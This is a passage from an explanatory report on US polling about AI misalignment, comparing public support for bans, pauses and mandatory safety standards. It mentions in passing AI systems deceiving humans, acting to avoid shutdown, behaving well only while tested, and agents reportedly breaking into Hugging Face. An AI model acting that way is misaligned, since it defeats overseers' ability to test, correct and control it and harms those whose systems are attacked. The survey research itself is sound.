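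Bullock and colleagues came closest to estimating these motives separately. They used their 2023 survey to calculate how strongly perceived risk and several kinds of trust each predicted support for bans and for slowing AI down, holding the other factors constant. They measured each link in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in support for bans | Change in support for slowing AI down |
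|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | +0.59 | +0.49 |
| Trust in government | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | no clear change | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.16 | −0.18 |

Trust in companies is a real example of the pattern in the invented example. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support bans, but this link disappeared once they controlled for perceived risk. People who distrust the companies seem to support bans mainly because they also think AI is dangerous.

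Perceived risk, by far the strongest predictor of ban support, was the average of respondents' agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. Respondents agreed least with the extinction statement. None of the four mentioned jobs, but someone who expected to be laid off could reasonably have agreed that AI might harm her personally. The strong link between perceived risk and ban support could therefore come from worry about jobs, misalignment or both.

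There is weak evidence that worry about jobs was not the main reason people supported bans. People with higher incomes were slightly more likely to support bans, while in the 2026 YouGov poll people with lower family incomes worried more about jobs.

### Electricity bills and data centers

Anger about data centers is a newer possible confounder. Someone may support stopping AI because they blame a nearby data center for their higher electricity bill. That person could support Senator Sanders's bill to halt data-center construction as easily as someone who fears AI itself.

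In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% of adults opposed a local data center in March 2026. When Gallup later asked people for their reasons in their own words, half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, about one in five local quality of life, and a similar share economic costs. Concerns about AI itself made up most of the remainder. The March Quinnipiac University Poll is less useful here because opponents could choose only from electricity costs, water use and noise.

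Even small costs seem to reduce support for data centers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which support for a local data center fell from 37% to 23% if the center would add $5 to the monthly energy bill. In the same poll, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, while 21% named job loss.

Researchers at the University of Virginia reached a different conclusion from a randomized experiment comparing attitudes to data centers, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own merits, but judge a proposed data center by their view of the whole AI industry. If so, dislike of AI leads people to oppose data centers, rather than the reverse. They may mention water and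 electricity simply because a planning board will listen to those objections.

Recent trends suggest that the two attitudes can move separately. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition rose by 12 points between its spring and summer surveys in 2026, while people's expectations of AI and views on regulation hardly changed. In Quinnipiac polls reported by Claims Journal, opposition to a local data center also rose, from 65% in March to 72% in September, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives stayed about the same. So far, growing opposition to data centers has not produced a matching increase in demand for AI regulation. It is more likely to distort answers to questions that mention data centers, such as the question about one of the three bans in the scale used by Bullock and colleagues.

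The prospect of jobs can also make people more favorable to data centers. Among supporters of a local data center, 55% told Gallup it would bring more jobs. Someone worried about employment might therefore welcome the construction work and still want AI held back.

### Are jobs a bad reason to want a pause?

People who support a pause to protect their jobs are not confused, and their support counts as much as anyone else's. A poll that finds 64% support for a pause is just as accurate if half the supporters are thinking about layoffs. Concern about jobs confounds only claims about why people want restrictions, such as the claim that Americans support a pause because they fear losing control of AI.

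That distinction is enough for a legislator deciding whether a vote for a moratorium would be popular, but not for one deciding when the moratorium should end. Most of the proposed conditional moratoriums would end with proof of safety or new safety rules. That would solve the problem for people worried about misalignment but could make things worse for people worried about work, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants is a better replacement for an employee. So the two groups could support the same pause for years and then disagree about lifting it.

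People's reasons for supporting restrictions also affect how long that support will last. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about whether AI threatens jobs or creates them. If job losses do not come, people who backed restrictions because of them may lose interest, however dangerous AI systems have become. Large-scale layoffs could increase support for a pause without any new evidence of misalignment.

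## How much does the public know about misalignment, and how firm are its views?

Pollsters have barely tested whether people know what misalignment is. Most Americans have heard a fair amount about AI, and about half feel more concerned than excited about it. The public seems fairly firm in wanting caution, but less firm in choosing between particular cautious policies, such as standards and a moratorium.

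### Hearing, worrying, believing and knowing

A headline about Americans' fear of AI could rest on whether people have heard of misalignment risk, worry about it, think it likely, or can explain it. A nurse may worry a great deal about AI without having heard of misalignment, and a programmer who can explain misalignment well may think it improbable.

The best recent question about how much people have heard covers only AI in general. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how much people had "heard, read, or seen" about AI, and 76% answered a moderate amount or more. That could include someone who had read only about students cheating with chatbots. Awareness of misalignment risk has probably grown since then. In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew huge attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*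 (2026) described an online panic that broke out as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers calculate the odds of human extinction.

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest record of public worry about AI. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. The phrase "daily life" brings to mind work, school and the internet, so the question measures general unease rather than views on misalignment.

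Concern can also be mild. When YouGov (2026) let people pick any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 23% chose "scared". Elsey and Moss asked in 2023 how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. They also criticized an earlier YouGov question, on which 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. People who gave that answer could have meant that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that the thought keeps them awake.

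Belief is easier to ask about directly. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Answers to such questions depend heavily on the time frame given. In YouGov's 2023 poll, which set no time limit, 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss found that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and only 9% within ten. None of these questions separates misalignment from other routes to extinction, such as a war fought with AI weapons.

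The 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute came closest to testing knowledge about misalignment. Bryson Gillette asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do various things, and scored 16 of the answers. Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged its ability to take action to avoid being shut down. A person would need to know these facts to take misalignment seriously, but could know them without understanding it. Someone who assumes the worst about AI would get both right without knowing why a system might resist its makers.

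Most people misunderstand how chatbots work, which suggests that few could give that explanation. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. The education researcher Punya Mishra reanalyzed the data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) and found that 28% chose the correct answer, that a chatbot uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Random guessing among the four answers would have scored 25%. Another 45% thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

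This matters because misalignment arises from the way developers train AI. They reward a system for good results without writing its rules line by line, so it can learn something other than what they wanted. On a separate question, a third of respondents thought programmers had written rules for how the AI should write. To them, a misbehaving AI would have a faulty instruction that somebody could find and correct. They might still want strict safety rules, but they would have little reason to doubt that those safety rules would work.

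Most of the support for standards and bans can't be broken down by how much respondents know about AI. None of the 35 questions in the AI Policy Institute toplines asks what respondents know or have heard about AI, so nobody can tell whether the people who chose standards over a ban understood the danger of AI "evading human control" differently from those who chose the ban. Bryson Gillette did better by including a self-rating of knowledge and a question about use alongside the scored items. Other polls often ask only about use. Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025), for example, found that 59% of adults had asked a chatbot something in the past month.

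### Frequent users and self-described experts

The evidence is against treating people who use AI every day, or who say they understand it, as the informed public. Researchers led by Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and asked them to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but the average score was 48%. Random guessing would average 50%, though respondents may have been able to say they didn't know.

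Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, and they averaged 49%. Since daily users were 27% of the sample, we can work out the approximate figures for everyone else:

Said they understood: (59 − 0.27 × 82) / 0.73 ≈ 50%

Average score: (48 − 0.27 × 49) / 0.73 ≈ 48%

Daily users were about 32 points more likely to claim understanding, but scored only about one point higher. The sample was made up of volunteers, but that would have to distort the comparison enormously to hide a real advantage. Mishra found the same pattern on an item about how chatbots answer questions, which 27% of regular users got right. Frequent users did do better on an item about how AI learns to write, so experience may teach people something, but it is unlikely to teach them about misalignment. A person who asks for a recipe and gets one has seen a system do what it was told, but can't tell from that how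 it would behave with more power or less supervision.

Academic research on "AI literacy", the ability to understand, use and judge AI, also suggests that people's ratings of their own ability are a poor guide to their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that gave the same people a self-rating questionnaire and a scored test. The correlation between the two was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.16), so self-ratings accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in scores. Poor tests do not seem to be the reason, because two different tests of AI knowledge correlated with each other at nearly 0.6.

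Three studies are weak evidence, especially as one research program produced all of them using German-speaking adults, and the largest contains an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics. But a separate study in Taiwan, *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), got a similar result, with low correlations between self-ratings and test scores among 288 current and trainee teachers. Its questionnaire and test covered the same four areas of competence, so a mismatch in subject matter can't easily explain the low correlations. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so a pollster can't correct self-ratings by lowering them all by the same amount. The problem isn't limited to AI. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus and colleagues, 2025) cites research in several fields where what people think they know has little or no relation to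 what they know.

In Bryson Gillette's poll, the two kinds of measure even give opposite results. The table shows the share of each group who expect something, such as government action, to stop advanced AI from being developed.

| Group | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low test score | 26% | 31% |
| Moderate test score | 16% | 24% |
| High test score | 8% | 15% |
| Say they have no AI knowledge | 13% | 20% |
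| Say they have a basic understanding | 12% | 17% |
| Say they have a working knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Say they have advanced or expert knowledge | 25% | 36% |

People who scored well on the knowledge test were half as likely as low scorers to expect anyone or anything to stop superhuman AI. People who called themselves advanced or expert were the most likely to expect it. A researcher who had only the self-ratings would conclude that knowledge makes people confident of prevention, which is wrong if the test is valid. Some self-described experts may be careless respondents who claimed expertise and clicked through the rest of the survey. Among high scorers, 80% rated their knowledge as basic or working, so at most 20% called themselves advanced or expert.

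### Opinions about laws that did not exist

People who know little about a subject can still answer questions about it, but their answers may not reflect any view they held before the interview. The political scientist Philip Converse made this argument in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

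Suppose that a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss coins. Half of the coin-tossers will land on the same side twice, so

*s* + (1 − *s*) / 2 = 0.65

which gives *s* = 0.30. On that simple model, seven people in ten were making up an answer. Converse had a cleverer piece of evidence too, from a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. If people had been changing their minds, their 1956 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers less well than their 1958 answers did, because more time had passed. The two predicted about equally well. That is what we would expect from a mixture of people who never change and people who answer at random. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes.

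Other researchers tested the idea by asking people about laws that did not exist. In the 1940s Sam Gill reported that 70% of people gave a view on a "Metallic Metals Act", although little record survives of his method. In better-documented experiments published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues found that about a third of respondents agreed or disagreed with repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act". Far fewer did so when interviewers first asked whether they had an opinion. The Washington Post asked about repealing the act again in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted repeal and others that Republicans in Congress did. Respondents tended to follow their party.

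These results need not mean that people answer at random. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who asked about real but obscure bills, argued that respondents guess a bill's content from its name and then apply attitudes they do hold. In 1975, Christopher Achen made a different objection to Converse, that vague questions can make people with steady opinions look erratic.

Elsey and Moss cite the 1980 experiments in their report on AI. They wrote that the subject was probably new to most respondents and that more work was needed to ensure questions were "eliciting meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions". They applied this caution to their own finding that more people supported a pause than opposed it.

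If people plainly lack a view on a question but few say they are not sure, some of their answers may be pseudo-opinions. The share who say they are not sure varies widely across AI questions.

| Question | Not sure |
|---|---|
| Has the government done too little or too much to regulate AI? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 1% |
| Should AI be more or less regulated? (YouGov) | 11% |
| Standards or a ban? (AI Policy Institute) | 13% |
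| Standards or no regulation? (AI Policy Institute) | 14% |
| A ban or no regulation? (AI Policy Institute) | 19% |
| Should the federal government block state AI laws? (YouGov) | 30% |
| Should federal or state governments take the lead? (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 33% |

Hardly anyone is unsure whether there should be more regulation, but about a third of people say they have no view on which level of government should provide it. This is some evidence that people aren't inventing answers to please the interviewer, since they could have invented an answer to the second question too. However, some polling organizations make it easier than others to answer "not sure", so small differences between their "not sure" rates mean little.

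The AI Policy Institute's three pairings fall in between. Two-thirds of people declined to give an opinion on the Public Affairs Act, compared with fewer than one in five on each pairing. But the Public Affairs Act came without a description, while the institute's respondents read a short paragraph on each option. Someone who had never thought about AI policy could quickly pick the paragraph that sounded more sensible. That choice would be a real reaction to the text, but it might change if the wording were different.

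### Do the answers last?

Converse tested how firm opinions were by asking the same people again. Annenberg did this in 2026, interviewing 1,241 people in February or March and again in June or July. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64 for AI's future impact on the country, 0.55 for local data centers, and 0.66 for how often they used AI. Opinions about AI's impact were thus about as stable as people's reports of their own AI use, and too stable to be random.

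The 0.64 is respectable by Converse's standards. Most of his policy questions had correlations below 0.5 over two years, and party loyalty had about 0.7, although he used a different statistic and a longer gap gives people more time to change their minds. The 0.64 also overstates the stability of opinion a little, because it leaves out about 150 people, presumably those who were unsure in at least one interview. It measures views of AI's impact, not the choice between standards and a ban, and Annenberg did not publish the same figure for its question on regulation.

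A steady total is weaker evidence of firm views than it seems. Pew's measure of concern has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, but people answering at random would also produce about the same total every year. Rutgers researchers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, ending at 46%, even though it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

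Party leaders' positions probably contributed to that swap, since the presidency changed hands in between. Support for strict regulation has not divided in the same way. In the 2026 survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted it. Trust in AI seems to depend much more on who is in charge than support for regulation does.

### Likely extinction, low priority

A firm belief that AI will probably end humanity ought to affect what a voter cares about. In The Argument's poll it hardly seems to. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without doing so. That leaves

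27% − 25% = 2%

who both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, we would expect 27% of the 6%, or 1.6%. Rounding means the true overlap could be anywhere from about 1% to 3%, so there may be some link, but most voters who gave AI priority did not say that extinction was likely. They must have had other reasons.

Some of the 27% may have been offering a pseudo-opinion, since "likely" is easy to say and films have made the idea familiar. But a person may also expect extinction in 200 years, believe that no politician can prevent it, or put immediate expenses such as rent first when choosing only two issues. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 42% picked nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, and few people would call those answers insincere because an election was fought over prices. A top-two ranking is not enough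 to support the headline claim that voters "don't care".

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compared it to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. AI already seemed to be gaining importance as an issue. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues in importance but found that it had risen more than any other over the previous year. The AI Policy Institute reported in June that 74% of likely voters expected it to become a more important political issue. Neither these polls nor The Argument's could measure the alarm that followed Coxon's resignation.

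### What people bring up themselves

When a poll lists possible answers, it can't show which ones respondents would have thought of themselves. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) avoids this problem, at least at the start, by first asking only how people felt, broadly speaking, about artificial intelligence. The firm had 1,087 adults speak their answers into a microphone in March and April 2026, then transcribed and sorted the answers.

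The largest group, 33%, was concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job loss, and the erosion of truth through misinformation and deepfakes. Only a few respondents touched on loss of control, remarking that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. A 52-year-old man quoted by Slingshot Strategies was worried about misuse, saying AI could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands".

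The number of people who raised regulation unprompted is good evidence that polling didn't create the demand for it. The near absence of misalignment from their answers is harder to interpret, because a respondent with a minute to talk will mention what comes to mind first, and for most people that isn't a rogue system. When Pew Research Center asked in February 2026 what technology people first think of when they think of AI, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Misalignment wasn't the most common fear when people were prompted, either. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, followed by people becoming mentally dependent on AI, at 56%.

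Slingshot's later questions supplied facts and warnings, so the answers don't show what people would raise unprompted, but they do show how soft some views are. Respondents were first told that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and then asked what they thought about AI in war. The main theme of their answers was opposition. When they were next told that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, faster than would have been possible without it, a plurality was supportive. Some people may have been drawing a fair distinction between an AI that analyzes data and one that decides whom to kill. Each question was also slanted toward the answer it got.

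### Can people judge the risk without understanding it?

People who don't understand misalignment can still have good reason to be cautious about AI. Few patients could explain how a blood-pressure pill works, yet most would object if a company sold one without testing it. They need to know only that the product could do serious harm, that the seller profits from playing the harm down, and that somebody competent can check. All three points apply to AI, and people can grasp them from ordinary experience. When Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, 70% said yes and 21% said no.

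Nuclear power is a similar case. Bullock and colleagues cite research in which people's trust in government substantially affected their attitudes to building or prohibiting nuclear plants, and other work in which people who trusted an industry were less willing to see it regulated. Trust is a crude guide, but not an irrational one for someone who can't inspect a reactor. A stable view can still be mistaken, and many energy experts think the public has overrated the dangers of nuclear power. But the comparison does show that people can have lasting opinions, and reasons for them, about a technology they could not describe.

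This defense works well for the general demand that companies prove their systems safe. It works less well for the choice between mandatory standards and a conditional moratorium, because the details of misalignment matter to that choice. Unlike a drug in a trial, a misaligned AI system might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested and has something to gain by passing. Someone who pictures AI testing as a drug trial will therefore tend to think that standards offer more protection than they may provide.

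Voters could leave that judgment to experts, as they do with medicines, but they would have to trust some experts first. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one adult in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was higher among the people who would most need that guidance, at 31% of those who said they had no knowledge of AI and 35% of those who had never used it.

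## Does learning about misalignment change which policy people want?

Reading about AI's dangers makes people more worried and more willing to support regulation and, in some studies, a pause. Researchers have not established whether learning about misalignment in particular changes whether people prefer mandatory standards or a moratorium. None of the studies below taught people about misalignment and then made them choose between the two.

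### Three predictions

Someone who learns how misalignment works might move toward supporting a ban. They would have less reason to trust standards once they knew that a misaligned system might behave well only during tests.

Learning about misalignment could move other people toward standards. Someone with only a vague fear of machines turning on their makers may see no remedy except to stop building them. Explanations of misalignment often cover how researchers look for it and try to correct it, so people may come to see the danger as an engineering problem that rules can manage.

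Learning about misalignment could also raise support for both policies. A person who becomes more worried, and compares each policy with having no rules, will like both policies more.

Which of these happens should depend on two beliefs: how likely a catastrophe is, and how much standards would help. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe that a person expects without any rules, *L* how bad it would be, and *e* the share of the risk that standards would remove. Suppose a moratorium removes all of the risk but costs *C* more than standards in delayed benefits. The person should then prefer the moratorium if

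(1 − *e*) × *p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose *L* = 100, *C* = 3 and *e* = 80%. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% expects a remaining loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 under standards. This is less than 3, so they prefer standards. If an article persuades them that the chance is 20%, the remaining loss rises to 4 and they prefer the moratorium. But if it also persuades them that standards would remove 90% of the risk, the loss falls back to 2 and they prefer standards again.

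Few people answer a poll by doing this sum, but it shows why an experiment that measures only how dangerous AI seems can't predict which policy people will choose. The third prediction is also compatible with either of the other two, because support for standards and for a moratorium could both rise when each is asked about separately, while answers to a forced choice between them shifted toward one.

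### Articles, headlines and a six-month pause

In May 2024, researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 American adults to read a mock news article about AI's benefits, one about its risks, or only a short definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the risk article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. It also raised agreement by 0.31 points that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The benefits article had no clear effect on either answer.

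That second statement resembles a conditional moratorium on new products, but the researchers did not ask about a ban or a pause on development. The risk article was mostly about everyday harms, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so readers learned little about misalignment from it. The comparison also isn't perfectly random, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a check that could not apply to the group without one.

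Warnings of extinction make AI seem modestly more dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about existential threats, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 people in 100 moved up one point and the rest gave the same rating as before.

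The extinction headlines did not distract people from harms such as bias and job loss, which remained their greater worry. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points, though the evidence for a rise was weaker in the third experiment. If a warning about extinction makes people somewhat more worried about AI in general, a change in their policy views may come from that general worry rather than from concern about extinction. The second experiment included questions on AI governance, but the main article reports effects only on perceived risks.

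In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans that measured support for regulation and for a pause separately. A control group read nothing, and three other groups each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe if bad actors used it or if it got out of control. One focused on the danger, one was more hopeful and highlighted promising safety work, and one moved from fear to hope.

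Participants then said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. All three articles raised support for the agency. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The frightening article had the largest effect on support for the pause.

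This fits the third prediction and suggests that how people learn about the danger affects which policy they want. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support either policy, while those who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. The hopeful article seems to have increased support for regulation partly by making regulation look effective. In the formula, the frightening article mainly raised *p*, while the hopeful one also raised *e*.

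But Johanna randomly assigned only the articles, not feelings or beliefs about effectiveness, so the explanation is less certain than the effects. People who already believed in regulation may have found the hopeful article more convincing. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Each article covered both misuse and misalignment, so the experiment can't show which danger influenced people.

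#### When the message recommends a policy

Some studies have taught people about the danger and told them what to do about it at the same time. Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports surveys of 300 Americans from the online platform Prolific in April 2023. Participants gave their views, read or watched a news item about AI risk, and answered again. The share who said yes to a government moratorium if laboratories did not pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%. The share who said "maybe" stayed at 34%, so the share who said no fell by 13 points.

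There was no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes may guess what change the researchers hope to see. Several of the items also argued for a pause. The highest support afterward, 52%, came from a group of 50 people who saw a CNBC segment on why AI needs a six-month pause. The danger may have persuaded them, or they may have accepted the expert's recommendation without taking in much about it. The surveys had no question about mandatory standards, so we don't know whether support for those would have risen just as much.

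Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) has the opposite problem, because it built its message around guardrails. The firm held focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026, and used dials to record their reactions. It found that one sequence worked with all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs and data centers, moves to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and then to possible catastrophes, and ends with government action.

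The focus groups are useful evidence that people across the political spectrum will accept misalignment as part of a case for standards. They don't show that learning about misalignment led people to prefer standards. A campaign for a moratorium could make the same argument but conclude that AI development should be paused, and the focus groups can't show how many people would have accepted that conclusion.

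#### Do people shut out warnings of extinction?

A fourth possibility is that warnings of extinction have little effect because people avoid thinking about them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing people, and gives three reasons to expect this: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience.

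The experiments count against a strong version of this argument. Extinction headlines made people rate the danger higher, and Johanna's frightening article increased the share who gave existential risk the highest possible rating from 2% to 9%. But the argument is about getting people to act, and Hoes and Gilardi's main article reports effects only on beliefs, although their study included questions about a petition for responsible AI development. Johanna did ask about action, and both the frightening and the hopeful article made people more likely to say they would look for information and discuss the risks. A weaker version of the argument could still be right, because these effects were small and people may not do what they said they would.

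### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

People might respond differently to an hour of argument than to a headline. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarized the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. A moderator, Greg Kestin, then presented counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) uses matched answers from 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event.

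Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the increase came from people who knew little or a moderate amount about the subject.

| Had heard or read about the risk | People | Gave a higher estimate afterward | Gave a lower one | Average change (percentage points) |
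|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end, people with less prior knowledge tended to give higher estimates than people with more. The newcomers were therefore not catching up with better-informed people. One explanation is that people shift a lot when they first hear a strong argument, and would shift partway back after hearing more of the debate. Another is that the better-informed had already taken the arguments into account. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their estimates, so the decline in the experts' estimates means little.

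The general public may not respond the same way. The audience chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. The speaker was also one of the two people who analyzed the results.

The surveys had no question about standards or a ban. Kestin and Soares did find that the share of respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but supporters of strict standards and supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence could both agree with that statement.

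### What do people who see more danger want?

People who see AI as dangerous tend to want more restrictions of every kind. Bullock and colleagues report that, in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans. Perceived risk therefore statistically accounts for 36% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 41% for bans.

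The two correlations are nearly the same, as the third prediction implies. They don't rule out the other predictions, because "slowing down" is not a mandatory standard and respondents didn't have to choose between policies. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Someone who dislikes AI and wants it banned may agree that it is dangerous because that supports their existing view.

The same survey roughly measured contact with AI by combining how often people used it with how often they came across news or stories about it. People with more contact were slightly less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.21) and of bans (−0.12). Once Bullock and colleagues accounted for age, gender and other background factors, the link with bans disappeared. People learn nothing about misalignment from most contact with AI, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that informed people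 want more restrictions.

The policies people support don't always follow from their beliefs about AI either. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which draws on the same survey, reports that 71.0% supported government regulation that slows down AI development, but only 48.9% said development was too fast. At least 22% of respondents therefore supported slowing AI development without saying it was too fast. If beliefs and policy support are this loosely connected, an article could change people's beliefs about AI without changing the policy they support, or the reverse.

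People who say they know more about AI tend to be both more concerned and more excited about it. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 50% of adults who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to be very or somewhat excited about AI (44% compared with 12%). Even if these self-ratings reflected real knowledge, which is doubtful, the results wouldn't suggest that knowledge leads people to one conclusion.

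#### Can AI researchers show what an informed public would want?

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 120 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and 400 American registered voters. Respondents chose whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Mandatory standards were not an option. Voters wanted a slower pace than the researchers did and rated existential risks as more likely. The researchers know far more than most people about how AI systems work, but their views may not predict what the public would think if it knew more, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge would reduce support for restrictions.

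In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked separately about regulation and a ban. In May 2024, they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about AI that could have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. Among researchers, 66% opposed a government ban on such systems. Among the public, 41% opposed a ban and 31% favored one. 66% of the public supported immediate regulation, while researchers split 41% to 40%.

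The public favored both policies more than researchers did, and both groups favored regulation more than a ban. But these views were about AI with subjective experience, not misaligned AI. A system could have feelings without pursuing the wrong goals, or the reverse.

Researchers also differ from the public in many ways besides knowledge. They work in the field that a ban would restrict, and people who thought AI too dangerous to build may have chosen another career. Of the 118 experts who completed the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 99 were men, and the average age was 32. In the Sentience Institute's data, men and younger adults were less likely than women and older adults to support slowing AI or banning advanced AI. A group made up mostly of young men would therefore tend to support these policies less, even if it knew no more about AI than the public.

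Their knowledge may not be the relevant kind, either. An expert in image recognition may have spent little time on how an AI system might resist correction. Comparing researchers who study misalignment with similar researchers who don't would be more informative, though the first group may have started studying it because they were already worried about it.

### Did the alarms of 2026 change the answers?

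Events in 2026 gave millions of people a reason to learn about misalignment. In July, news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in September, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought warnings of human extinction to a wide audience. If learning about misalignment strongly affects policy views, repeated polls might show a change.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
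| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, October 2026 |

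The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey has the best design because it interviewed 1,241 people in both waves, so it could measure how the same individuals had changed. The share of them who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to +7.1), which could be chance. The survey also has the worst timing. Its second wave ended on 19 July, too early to capture September's warnings or much of the reaction to the Hugging Face attack, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test.

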